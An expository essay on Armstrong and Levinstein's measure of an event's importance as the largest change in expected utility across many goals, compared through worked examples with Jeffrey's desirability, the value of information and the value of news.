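# Measuring how consequential an event is by what learning of it changes for many different goals

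## Where the idea comes from and the concepts it needs

People rank events by how much they matter. A national election, for example, matters more than the choice of a plant for a back garden. It is harder to say what the ranking rests on, because every event has physical effects that spread. In *Low impact*, an article on designing AI systems with few side effects, Yudkowsky (2016) points out that the twitch of a thumb sends out gravitational ripples, which will eventually exert infinitesimal forces on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Counting the things an event affects would therefore rank a thumb twitch equal to a world war. Measuring how far things move works little better, because in a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences soon grow into large ones. The flap of a butterfly's wings may determine whether a hurricane forms a year later.

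One proposal starts from goals instead of particles. For each of many different goals, it compares how well the goal would be expected to fare if one learned that the event had happened with how well it would be expected to fare if one learned that it had not. The event is as consequential as the largest difference between these expectations, so it is inconsequential if they nearly agree for every goal. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sketched the idea in a forum post (Armstrong (2012), *The mathematics of reduced impact*). He and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein later gave it a formula (Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*). They wanted a way to build AI systems that change the world little, but the formula applies equally well to a treaty, a flood or a canal.

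Whether this measure can define significance is an open question. A good definition would give high scores to the events that matter, and those scores would depend mainly on the events themselves and less on someone's choice of goals, scale and prior beliefs.

### Worlds, probabilities and goals

The proposal takes its terms from probability and decision theory, and one small example introduces most of them. A harbour town may or may not dig a canal to an inland river. Some years later, the town's trade is in one of four states: dead, thin, steady or booming.

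A *possible world* is one way everything could go, down to the last detail. In one world, the town digs the canal, trade booms and the harbourmaster eats fish on the first of May. Another world differs only in what the harbourmaster eats that day. An *event* is a set of worlds. The event "the town digs the canal" is the set of all worlds in which the town digs it. We write X for this event and not-X for the set of all other worlds.

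The *prior* is the set of probabilities someone holds before learning whether X happened. A merchant who has heard only rumours might give the canal a probability of 1/4 and a trade boom a probability of 1/5. The *conditional probability* of a boom given X is the probability the merchant should give to a boom after learning X and nothing else. The merchant finds it by discarding every world without a canal and scaling up the probabilities of the remaining worlds until they add to one. The probability of a boom might be 1/2 with the canal and 1/10 without it, which fits the prior because 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/10 = 1/5.

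The comparison between 1/2 and 1/10 does not use the merchant's probability of 1/4 for the canal. Armstrong and Levinstein need this feature because their X is an AI system being switched on, which its builders regard as almost certain. The comparison still makes sense as long as not-X has a probability above zero.

Conditional probabilities track evidence, which is not always the same as cause. If only rich towns dig canals, then news of a canal is also news of a rich town, and the merchant should expect better trade even if the canal silts up within a month. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that one could use counterfactual suppositions instead to measure what X causes, but they keep to ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. This works in their case because chance decides whether the AI turns on. The signal that activates it runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has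 a tiny chance of blocking it. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* explained why the decision should be left to pure chance. If it were made by a politician who had promised to switch the system on, and the system stayed off, that would hint that something had happened to the politician, such as a brain tumour. Historical events are not triggered by a random device like this, so for them the difference between evidence and cause still matters.

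A *utility function* gives each possible world a number, which is higher the better that world fulfils some goal. For the harbour, one utility function might count the ships that dock in a year and another the herons that nest in the estuary. In decision theory a utility function normally represents what a particular agent prefers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to construct one. Suppose someone's favourite holiday destination is Cardiff, followed by Bangkok and then Amsterdam. We can offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until they have no preference. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok therefore gets 3/4 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1,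 or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, which makes it difficult to compare different goals.

*Expected utility* is the average of the utilities, weighted by probability. On the first scale, the holiday lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same as Bangkok's.

For a single goal, the *expectation gap* is the expected utility given X minus the expected utility given not-X. Armstrong and Levinstein's *importance measure* is the largest gap, ignoring sign, across a *family of goals*. They also let the *background facts* vary. These are other truths, compatible with both X and not-X, that one may take as known when calculating the gap. For example, a canal may make little difference to expected trade in general, but a large difference if one already knows that the rival port has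 burned down.

### From an unimportant fact to a family of goals

Armstrong's 2012 post began with the example of someone playing chess against the computer Deep Blue, who can predict very little about the game except that they will lose. Armstrong thought that with a superintelligent AI, people could similarly predict little about the world except that the AI would achieve its goal. If that goal were to fill the universe with paperclips, it would be the most important fact anyone knew, and the name of the next US president would hardly matter. He then reasoned that if an AI system has little impact, its goal is not particularly important to know, and the world would look much the same without the system.

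To make this precise, Armstrong considered comparing the fact that the AI exists with all the other evidence about the world, and requiring the other evidence to be more important. He admitted that he had no clear way to measure the importance of a piece of information. The amount of information is a poor measure because much evidence is redundant. One more cat video, for example, adds almost nothing to twenty trillion others. He therefore considered compressing the evidence first, but after compression every remaining bit seems about as informative as any other. The name of the next president then counts as much as the name of the plant in his back garden, since a plant of another species would move particles differently and, within eight minutes, change the positions of even the atoms in the sun. Armstrong suspected that real observers avoid treating such facts as equally important because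 they track averages, such as temperature and pressure, and ignore the rest.

The 2012 post does not use a family of goals. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong (2013) still called the approach through evidence the most promising of his ideas, and he tried to build an example of it that he admitted was unrealistic.

The 2015 paper supplied the missing purpose for which information could be important. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest taking a large set of utility functions and checking that "knowing X makes little expected difference for any of them". By this test, the species of the garden plant matters little. It affects where countless particles end up, but an observer can't foresee how, so learning it doesn't change the expected utility of a goal about wages or herons. Learning the president's name changes the expected utility of a great many goals. Only a goal about the garden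 itself would make the species more important than the name, which suggests that the measure depends heavily on which goals are in the set.

The proposal is one of several candidate definitions of low impact in the paper, and it takes up one short section. Others include comparing the probabilities of worlds described by millions of assorted variables, and checking whether anyone could later detect that the AI had been on. Whichever definition they chose, the authors meant to subtract the measured impact from the AI's score as a penalty. The paper is dated 2015 but came out online only in May 2017, when Armstrong posted a link to it and described it as a write-up of the earlier ideas (Armstrong (2017), *Paper on reduced impact ideas*).

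The measure scores an event as high impact if learning of it would lead someone to revise their expectations about something that bears on some goal. The score therefore depends on what that person already believes, as Armstrong and Levinstein intend. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they do not want to count it as high impact, because many minor things could have swung an election that close. They want the measure to count change that one could have predicted beforehand, though a historian who knows the result may still want to call the breakfast decisive.

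The same issue had come up in 2012, in the discussion under Armstrong's post. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI's answer might make its reader sneeze, and that the sneeze might prevent a hurricane. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Armstrong's penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that a sneeze hardly changes what anyone should believe about hurricanes. In his model, a hurricane depends on a million small events, and flipping any one of them flips the outcome. If even one of the others is a fair coin toss as far as the observer knows, learning about the sneeze leaves the probability of a hurricane at exactly one half. A commenter answered with a case in which the AI can foresee the consequences. Its answer amounts to proving a theorem, which leads to new applied physics and then to a new source of energy. This example is a problem for anyone who hoped to get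 harmless answers out of an AI, but much less of a problem for a measure of significance, because a theorem with such important foreseeable results ought to get a high score.

### Many goals or one standard of value

A more familiar way to judge an event is to fix one standard of value and ask how much better or worse the event makes the world by that standard. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) breaks that change in value into three factors. It applies to an event that affects how long some feature of the world, such as a custom or an institution, lasts. Persistence is how long the feature lasts given the event. Contingency is the fraction of that duration which the event accounts for. Significance, in this technical sense, is the value the event adds divided by the time it adds to the feature's duration.

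In their worked example, a feature can contribute values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. Without the event, the feature would exist only in periods 2 and 3; with the event, it exists in all four. Persistence is therefore 4 and contingency is 1/2. Significance is 9/2, the average of the 1 and the 8 in the two added periods. The product is 4 × 1/2 × 9/2 = 9, which is the value the event added. When the outcome is uncertain, they replace the known amounts with expected value and expected duration. The result is very close to a signed expectation gap for a single goal, total value.

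The importance measure differs from the framework mainly in using many goals instead of one, and the difference matters when good and bad effects cancel. Suppose the canal enriches the harbour's merchants and ruins its fishermen, and that the gain exactly offsets the loss by some standard of value. The canal then changes nothing overall by that standard, but few people in the town would call it inconsequential. If the family of goals includes both the merchants' income and the fishermen's catch, the canal gets a high score, even if the townspeople never agree on how to weigh one livelihood against the other. This seems to count somewhat in the proposal's favour.

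In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, the philosopher Guy Kahane defends a single standard of importance. He argues that a thing is important, relative to some domain, to the degree that it makes a difference to the overall intrinsic value in that domain, compared with the other things there. Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself and not as a means. Because importance on this account depends on comparison, Ben Jonson would have been a far more important writer had Shakespeare died very young, even if Jonson's own influence had stayed the same. Armstrong and Levinstein start from a similar thought, that a low-impact AI should not stand out as more informative than other facts, but their formula scores X without comparing it to other facts.

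Kahane agrees with Armstrong and Levinstein that physical effect alone is not enough. He imagines a device that lets people on Earth change the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies, where there is no life and never could be. The device would have an enormous causal reach, but using it would be frivolous, because no arrangement of the planets is better than any other. The two approaches can give different results here, because if the family contains a goal about where those planets are, turning the device on produces a large expectation gap. Armstrong and Levinstein want a family wide enough to catch unforeseen dangers, and such a family could easily contain a goal of that sort.

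Kahane calls importance of this kind "descriptive". Something can be important for counting blades of grass, he writes, but that gives nobody a reason to pay attention unless they already want to count grass. Every expectation gap is descriptive importance for a given goal, and it is not obvious that collecting many of them yields importance that deserves attention. A defender of the measure could restrict the family to goals that people have or might have, which is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's own first suggestion. That would probably remove the lifeless planets, but it would also require a judgement about which goals are worth counting, and using many goals was appealing partly because it seemed to make such a judgement unnecessary.

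## Computing the gap in expected utility

In symbols, the expectation gap for a utility function u is

E(u|X) − E(u|not-X),

where the vertical bar means "given". A positive gap means that X is good news for the goal, and a negative gap means that it is bad news.

Suppose a surveyor replaces the merchant's rough guesses with a full forecast. The surveyor divides the possible futures of the harbour town's trade into boom, growth, decline and collapse, and estimates the probability of each with and without the canal.

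| Condition of trade | With the canal | Without the canal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Growth | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Decline | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Collapse | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Four parties in the town have a stake in the result. The merchant wants trade to boom or grow, so those two conditions have a utility of 1 and the others 0. The port authority cares how well trade does, and scores the four conditions 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from best to worst. The newspaper sells well after any dramatic change, so a boom and a collapse each have a utility of 1 and the other two conditions 0. A birdwatcher hopes for a collapse, because herons would return to the empty quays.

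The port authority's expected utility with the canal is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2/3. Without the canal, the same calculation gives 1/3. The other three goals are all-or-nothing, so each one's expected utility is its probability of success.

| Goal | Expected utility with the canal | Expected utility without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Port authority | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
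| Newspaper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Birdwatcher | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The largest gap, ignoring sign, is the merchant's 0.4, which is the canal's score on the importance measure for this family of goals, assuming no background facts. The four gaps average 0.258 in size. Armstrong and Levinstein's choice of the largest gap makes sense if the aim is to catch danger, because adding the goals of 96 residents with no interest in trade would lower the average to about 0.01 but leave the largest gap at 0.4. If we kept the signs, the average of the original four gaps would be only 0.108, because the birdwatcher's loss would offset most of the merchant's gain.

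A quicker way to compute the gap is to multiply each difference in the last column of the first table by the utility of that condition and add up the results. The differences sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every utility leaves the gap unchanged. But doubling every utility doubles the gap, so the four parties can be compared only because they all use a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, no goal that depends only on the condition of trade could have a gap above 0.4, because the merchant's goal assigns 1 to exactly the conditions that the canal makes more probable and 0 to the rest. Statisticians call this maximum the total variation distance.

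### Desirability as news value

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory on the two quantities in the subtraction in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, long before the importance measure existed. In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey defines the desirability of a proposition A as E(u|A), the expected utility given that A is true. The expectation gap is therefore the desirability of X minus the desirability of not-X.

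Earlier theories treated a person's acts, the states of the world and the outcomes as different kinds of thing. Jeffrey treated them all as propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly identify propositions with sets of possible worlds. An act is then a proposition that someone has the power to make true. People can also have preferences about propositions outside anyone's power, as in Jeffrey's example of preferring that tomorrow be sunny rather than rainy. A measure of significance can therefore cover floods and earthquakes, which can matter as much as decisions.

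Philosophers also call desirability *news value*, because it measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true. Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes Jeffrey's utilities as measuring how strongly the news of an act indicates that desirable results will follow. An act can indicate desirable results without causing them, as with the canal that only rich towns dig.

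Jeffrey's theory also justifies describing the harbour with only four conditions. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition holds. Joyce notes that the result doesn't depend on how finely we divide those ways. We could split "boom" into a thousand varieties and get the same answer, provided that the utility of "boom" is that same kind of average over its varieties.

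That average may also depend on the canal. Suppose the canal company charges tolls, and the merchant values good trade with tolls at 0.9 instead of 1. The merchant's expected utility with the canal is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.33, although the surveyor's forecast hasn't changed. The simpler figures in the table assume that each goal depends only on the condition of trade.

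Desirability by itself doesn't rank events by how consequential they are, because it leaves out the alternative. In an example from *Decision*, someone who lives by the motto "death before dishonour" is unsure whether either will happen. With the probabilities and utilities Jeffrey assigns, the news of death has a desirability of 0.5 and the news of dishonour −2.9, so dishonour is the worse news. Yet staying alive, at 6.8, is better news than keeping one's honour, at 5.5, so the ranking of two events doesn't determine the ranking of their alternatives.

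Subtracting gives a gap of −6.3 for death and −8.4 for dishonour. Dishonour is therefore more consequential for this person, but the best news would be to learn of survival. This is because death was more probable, at 0.66 against 0.34 for dishonour, so ruling it out would be a greater relief.

### Surprise and consequence

The relation between news and consequence is exact. Let p be the prior probability of X. Before learning whether X happened, a person's expected utility is the weighted average of the two conditional ones:

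E(u) = p × E(u|X) + (1 − p) × E(u|not-X).

Subtracting this from E(u|X), and then from E(u|not-X), gives

E(u|X) − E(u) = (1 − p) × gap,

E(u|not-X) − E(u) = −p × gap.

Learning that X happened therefore moves the expectation by the gap multiplied by the prior probability that X would not happen. If the merchant is 90 per cent sure of the canal, the prior expectation is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. News that the town has dug the canal raises this to 0.7, a change of only 0.04, while news that it has not lowers it to 0.3, a change of −0.36. If the merchant had given the canal a probability of only 1/4, the two changes would be +0.3 and −0.1. The gap is 0.4 in both cases, because the canal's consequence depends on how the two futures differ and not on how much the news surprises the merchant, given what the merchant already believed.

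Jeffrey's own scale for desirability combines the gap with the probability of X. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that Jeffrey set the desirability of a tautology, such as "either the town digs the canal or it doesn't", to zero. Good news is then positive, bad news is negative, and anything already certain is zero because it isn't news. On this scale, the desirability of X is (1 − p) × gap.

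Schwarz shows how this scale can change when someone learns something. Suppose two worlds are equally probable, one worth +1 and the other −1, and a person learns that the second is actual. The desirability of that fact stays at −1 if the worlds keep their original values, but becomes 0 if the zero moves so that certainties remain neutral. Schwarz thinks it would be a mistake to argue over which is correct, like arguing over Celsius and Fahrenheit. The expectation gap does not depend on this choice, because moving the zero shifts both of its terms equally. In this example, the second world is 2 units worse than the first on either scale.

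The difference between surprise and consequence also matters for everyday judgements about what is a big deal. In *Deducing Impact*, an illustrated post in a series on AI safety, Alex Turner (2019) gave readers fifteen minutes to find one sentence that explains such judgements. The post includes several test cases. A traffic jam is a big deal to commuters who are running late, but to hardly anyone else. Learning that the sun won't explode would be a big deal to people who had grown up expecting it to, but Turner writes that it has zero impact on the rest of us, because we already expected it.

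One reader answered that the impact of an event on you is the absolute difference between your expected utility given that the event will happen and your expected utility now. This is close to a one-goal version of the importance measure, but it compares X with the present state of belief instead of with not-X. By the first identity above, it equals (1 − p) times the size of the gap. This matches how we feel about the sun. We are almost certain that it won't explode, so 1 − p is almost zero, and we feel almost nothing when told that it won't.

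The reader's formula has a serious defect as a measure of significance, though. It gives the sun's survival a score near zero because everyone expects it, even though few facts matter more to life on Earth. Every famous event in history would score exactly zero, because anything widely known to have happened has a probability of one. The gap handles the sun better, since it compares a world with the sun to a world without it. For famous past events, p is already one, so the expectation given not-X can't be computed. A historian has to use probabilities that somebody could have held before the event.

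The gap can also change when p does. It stayed fixed in the merchant's case because the probabilities of a boom with and without the canal were the same whether p was 0.9 or 1/4. News that the town council has voted for the canal might well change p and leave those probabilities alone. But news that prospectors have found silver upriver would probably change all three, because silver makes a canal more likely and also improves trade without one.

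Jeffrey calls the constancy of these conditional probabilities *rigidity*, and suggests in *Decision* that it distinguishes a cause from its effect. If the probabilities of a boom with and without a canal stay fixed as p varies, the probabilities of a canal with and without a boom must change. For an engineer whose only goal is that the canal exists, a trade boom is good news because it is evidence of a canal. But the gap is about 0.12 if the prior probability of the canal was 0.9, and about 0.39 if it was 1/4. So when an event is a symptom of what someone cares about, its measured importance depends on how likely they already thought that outcome was.

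### Zero gaps and background facts

The newspaper's gap is zero even though the canal affects its front page. The canal raises the chance of a boom from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers the chance of a collapse by the same amount, so the newspaper will probably print a different story but is no more likely to have a dramatic one.

People disagree about whether such an event should count as important. Turner answered the exercise in the next post, *Attainable Utility Theory* (2019), where a commenter proposed a harder case. You know of a planet where some aliens are happy and others suffer, in proportions that cancel exactly by your own moral standard, and then you learn that something vaporised it long ago. Your expected utility and plans don't change, but the commenter still felt that this was a big deal. Turner replied that it felt only like learning a new fact. The expectation gap for your own goal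 is zero, which fits Turner's view, but a family with separate goals for the aliens' joy and their suffering gives nonzero gaps, which fits the commenter's. Separate goals for the merchants and the fishermen kept their gains and losses from cancelling in the same way.

The taxi driver in the same discussion, by contrast, has a gap of zero. The driver needs the passenger's address to do the job, and it determines every turn the driver will make, but the driver likes no address better than any other. The gap for a goal can therefore be zero even when the news is very useful to whoever pursues that goal.

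A gap can also be zero because the effect of the event depends on something nobody knows yet. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a goal has a utility of 1 if exactly one of them lands heads and 0 otherwise. Let X be "the first coin lands heads". Given X, the goal is achieved if the second coin lands tails. Given not-X, it is achieved if the second coin lands heads. Both have a probability of 1/2, so the gap is zero, and by this test the first coin doesn't matter.

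Now suppose we know that the second coin landed tails. The goal succeeds if the first coin lands heads and fails if it lands tails, so the gap is 1. If we know instead that the second coin landed heads, the gap is −1. The first coin decides the outcome in both cases, but in opposite directions, so the two gaps cancel when we average over the second coin.

Armstrong and Levinstein include background facts in their formula, which catches cases like this. In full, the importance measure is

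R = max |E(u|S ∪ X) − E(u|S ∪ not-X)|,

where the maximum runs over every goal u in the family 𝒰 and every set of facts S drawn from a large stock ℱ. The expression S ∪ X means that one assumes the facts in S together with X. To find R, pick a goal and a set of facts, compute the gap as if those facts were known, and ignore its sign. Then repeat this for every combination and keep the largest result. One of the sets is the empty set, which gives the ordinary gap, so adding background facts can raise the score but never lower it.

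The harbour example shows the effect in a less artificial case. Suppose there is an even chance that a fire has destroyed the rival port down the coast, whether or not the town digs its canal. The surveyor's forecast then splits into four columns.

| Condition of trade | Rival burned, canal | Rival burned, no canal | Rival standing, canal | Rival standing, no canal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
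| Growth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Decline | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Collapse | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two canal columns average to the original forecast with the canal, and the other two average to the original forecast without it, so all four ordinary gaps are unchanged. If the rival port has burned down and the stock includes this fact, the merchant's gap rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the newspaper's from 0 to 0.4. The importance measure is then 0.5. If the rival is still standing, the newspaper's gap is −0.4, because the canal then mainly prevents a collapse that would have sold papers. The newspaper's ordinary gap was zero only because these two effects cancel, as with the coins.

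Each set of background facts has to be compatible as a whole with both X and not-X, even if each fact is compatible with both on its own. Suppose X is "the first coin landed heads", both coins landed heads, and the stock contains the facts "the second coin landed heads" and "the two coins match". Each fact alone is compatible with both X and not-X. Together they imply X, so there are no worlds left in which not-X is true, and the gap is undefined.

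*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of research on low-impact AI, restates the measure for an AI system's individual actions, so X becomes taking a particular action and not-X becomes doing nothing. Its version also adds only one background fact at a time instead of a set, which can give a different answer. For example, if three fair coins are flipped and a goal succeeds when the number of heads is odd, the gap for the first coin stays at zero when one other coin's result is known and rises to 1 only when both are known. The two versions agree if the stock of background facts also contains combined facts, such as "the second coin landed heads and the third landed tails". In either version, the choice of stock matters a great deal, because a rich enough one can make a trivial event look decisive.

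Naiff and Goel also treat comparing expected values as only one way to compare how a goal fares with and without the action. An expected value can stay the same when the risk changes. Suppose that without the canal the town faced an even chance of growth or decline, and that with it the town faced an even chance of boom or collapse. The port authority's expected utility would be 1/2 either way, so its gap would be zero despite the much greater risk. If its scores are utilities in decision theory's sense, zero is the right gap for it, because the scores already reflect its attitude to gambles and it would be indifferent between the two futures. The newspaper would not be indifferent, and its gap would be 1, the largest possible on its scale.

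## How the gap differs from the value of information in decision theory

Decision theory has a standard measure of what it is worth to learn the answer to a question. This *value of information* is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning the answer before choosing. It differs from the expectation gap, as the taxi driver case showed. The statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the value of sample data in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and the engineer Ronald Howard made the idea a regular tool of decision analysis a few years later. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice after each possible answer, averaged over the answers, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without any answer.

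### A prize behind one of two doors

Suppose a prize of 100 is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door, and a contestant may open one. Let X be "the prize is behind the left door".

| Choice | Given X | Given not-X |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 100 | 0 |
| Open the right door | 0 | 100 |

If the contestant has settled on the left door, their expected winnings are 100 given X and 0 given not-X, so the gap is 100. If the contestant learns where the prize is and can choose again, they win 100 in either case, so the gap is 0. The value of information is 50, because an informed contestant wins 100 and an uninformed one expects 50.

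The gap compares the two columns of the table to see whether the contestant does better when the prize is on the left or when it is on the right. The value of information instead compares the contestant's choices within each column. A contestant who would have opened the left door anyway gains nothing from hearing that the prize is there and 100 from hearing that it isn't, so the value of the information is the average, 50.

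In symbols, let V(X) be the expected payoff of the best choice for someone who knows that X is true, V(not-X) the same for someone who knows that it is false, and V₀ the expected payoff of the best choice for someone who knows neither. If p is the prior probability of X, then

value of information = p × V(X) + (1 − p) × V(not-X) − V₀.

When the choice is re-made after learning whether X happened, the gap is V(X) − V(not-X). The value of information also uses these two values, but it includes a term for the uninformed choice, which the gap does not.

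Whether the gap in the importance measure is more like the 100 or the 0 depends on how people would respond to X. A utility function scores whole worlds, including what the people in them find out and do. Suppose X is that a country drives on the right instead of the left. Drivers there know the rule and follow it, so the expected number of crashes is about the same given X and given not-X, and a goal about road safety has almost no gap. The value of information is still large, because a visitor who didn't know the rule would be in great danger.

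The gap can also be large when the value of information is zero. Suppose an asteroid that nobody can stop might hit Earth this week, and X is that it hits. A goal has a utility of 100 if humanity survives the week and 0 if it doesn't. The gap is −100 whatever anyone does, but the value of information for this goal is zero, because every choice leads to 0 if the asteroid hits and to 100 if it misses. People might still want to know so that they could spend their last days with their families, but then the information is valuable for a different goal. A way to deflect the asteroid would help with survival, and the value of being able to decide whether X happens is called the *value of control*.

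The asteroid example seems to strongly favour the gap as a definition of significance. The end of humanity matters more than the location of a game-show prize, but if survival is the only goal, the value of information ranks the prize's location higher. The value of information is also a poor measure of how significant past events were. It is too late to act differently before an ancient earthquake, so learning that it happened is valuable only for future decisions, such as where to build. The gap isn't limited in this way because it doesn't require anyone to have a choice.

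### Why free information is never worth less than nothing

Unlike the gap, the value of information can't be negative, at least for someone who maximises expected utility and gets the information for free. Let a be the best choice without the information. Its expected payoff is the average of its expected payoffs given X and given not-X, weighted by the probabilities of X and not-X. Someone who learns whether X is true can still choose a in either case, and will choose something else only if it has a higher expected payoff. So their expected payoff is at least as high as a's in each case, and therefore on average.

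The same result can be shown on a graph. Let q be the contestant's probability that the prize is on the left. Opening the left door has an expected payoff of 100q, and opening the right door has an expected payoff of 100(1 − q). Each payoff is a straight line when plotted against q. The best choice gives the higher of the two, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at a payoff of 50, where q is 1/2. Economists call this graph the *value function*. More choices add more lines, but the highest line at each point always forms a *convex* curve, which means that a straight segment joining two points on the curve never passes below it. Information replaces the prior with one of several possible later beliefs, whose average is the prior. Because the curve is convex, the average payoff after learning is on or above the curve at the prior, while the payoff without learning is on the curve at the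 prior. The vertical distance between the two payoffs is the value of information.

The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version of this proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that he was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and much else. On the view Ayer was attacking, probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, so both figures are correct, and it is unclear why a bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that a bettor who looks at more evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who doesn't. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published one about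 repeated bets in 1931.

Good's inequality is an equality when the information couldn't change the decision. De Lara and Gossner (2022), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, show that information has a positive value if and only if some choice that was optimal beforehand might stop being optimal afterwards. One of their examples has two possible states of the world and three choices. The first choice gives a payoff of 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, the second gives 2 in either state, and the third gives 0 in the first state and 2.5 in the second. The second choice is best as long as the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. A person who starts at 1/2 gains nothing from evidence that is sure to leave them within that range. If they could learn the state for certain, they would get 3 or 2.5 with equal probability instead of 2, so the information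 would be worth 0.75.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions that Good's result needs besides free information, and cites the work that showed what goes wrong without each one. The person's choice must not change the probabilities of the states, as it would if withdrawing money from a bank made the bank more likely to collapse. The person must also be dynamically consistent, meaning they will act on the information in the way they now think best. A gambler who knows that good news makes them reckless may prefer not to hear it. A more technical condition is that the prior probabilities add up to one, even when there are infinitely many possibilities. Finally, other people may react to the information, and Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that this can leave people worse off. For example, if everyone learns which houses will burn down this year,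 nobody can buy fire insurance for those houses.

Good's result also assumes that people know the relevant probabilities and maximise expected utility. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, model people who know only some of the probabilities, and find that information can have negative value for those who dislike not knowing the rest. They also cite an experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which most participants with this dislike treated information as having negative value.

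The gap depends on fewer conditions than the value of information does. It requires well-defined expectations given X and given not-X, but it doesn't require that anyone choose well or that other people stay unaware of what happened. If news of a coming fire makes insurers withdraw, the gap includes the effects of their withdrawal.

### What one piece of news is worth

The value of information is an average over possible answers, taken before the answer is known. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) instead measure the worth of one piece of news after someone has heard it. Their *value of news* is how much better the best choice under the new beliefs is than the best choice under the old ones, with both choices judged by the new beliefs. For the contestant who had picked the left door, the news that the prize is on the right is worth 100 and the news that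 it is on the left is worth 0. The average value of news over everything one might hear always equals the value of information, which is 50 here.

This differs from Jeffrey's news value, which measures how welcome the news is. News that the prize is on the right is very unwelcome to someone who must keep the left door, but very valuable to someone who can still switch doors.

Frankel and Kamenica illustrate the value of news with a choice that depends on a threshold. Suppose someone can accept or refuse a bet that pays 0.5 if a claim is true and loses 0.5 if it is false. If they believe the claim with probability q, accepting has an expected payoff of q − 0.5, so they should accept when q is above 0.5. If news raises q from 0.49 to 0.9, they switch from refusing to accepting, which gains them an expected 0.4 under their new belief. Raising q from 0.51 to 0.9 is almost as large a change in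 belief, but it is worth nothing because they would have accepted anyway.

The expectation gap doesn't depend on thresholds. If a goal has a utility of 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, moving the claim's probability from 0.49 to 0.9 raises the goal's expected utility by 0.41, and moving it from 0.51 to 0.9 raises it by 0.39. Frankel and Kamenica's main results show that the size of such a change is not the value of news in any decision.

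They call a measure of information *valid* if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, for every pair of old and new beliefs. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it has three properties. It is zero for news that doesn't change a person's beliefs, and it is never negative. It is also *order-invariant*, which means that when two pieces of evidence arrive one after the other, the expected total is the same whichever comes first.

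The absolute change in expected utility has the first two properties but lacks order-invariance, as we can check with the doors. Suppose the contestant must keep the left door, so their expected winnings start at 50. A guard knows where the prize is, and a guest has heard a rumour that is right three times out of four. If the guard speaks first, expected winnings move by 50, either up to 100 or down to 0, and the guest then changes nothing, so the total is 50. If the guest speaks first, expected winnings move by 25, to either 75 or 25. From 75, the guard will raise them by 25 with probability 3/4 or lower them by 75 with probability 1/4, for an expected movement of 37.5. The case of 25 is symmetrical, so the expected total in this order is 62.5.

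The value of news passes the test for a contestant who can switch doors. The guard's news is worth 50 on average if it comes first. If the guest speaks first, the rumour is worth 25 on average. The contestant then has the wrong door with probability 1/4, so the guard's news is worth another 25, for the same total of 50.

Frankel and Kamenica show that this failure is general, because no *metric* is valid. A metric is a measure of distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical points, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The value of news violates the triangle inequality. In the threshold example, moving directly from 0.4 to 0.9 is worth 0.4. Moving first from 0.4 to 0.6 is worth 0.1, and moving on from 0.6 to 0.9 is worth nothing, because the person has already accepted the bet and only becomes more confident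 in it. The detour is therefore worth only 0.1 in total.

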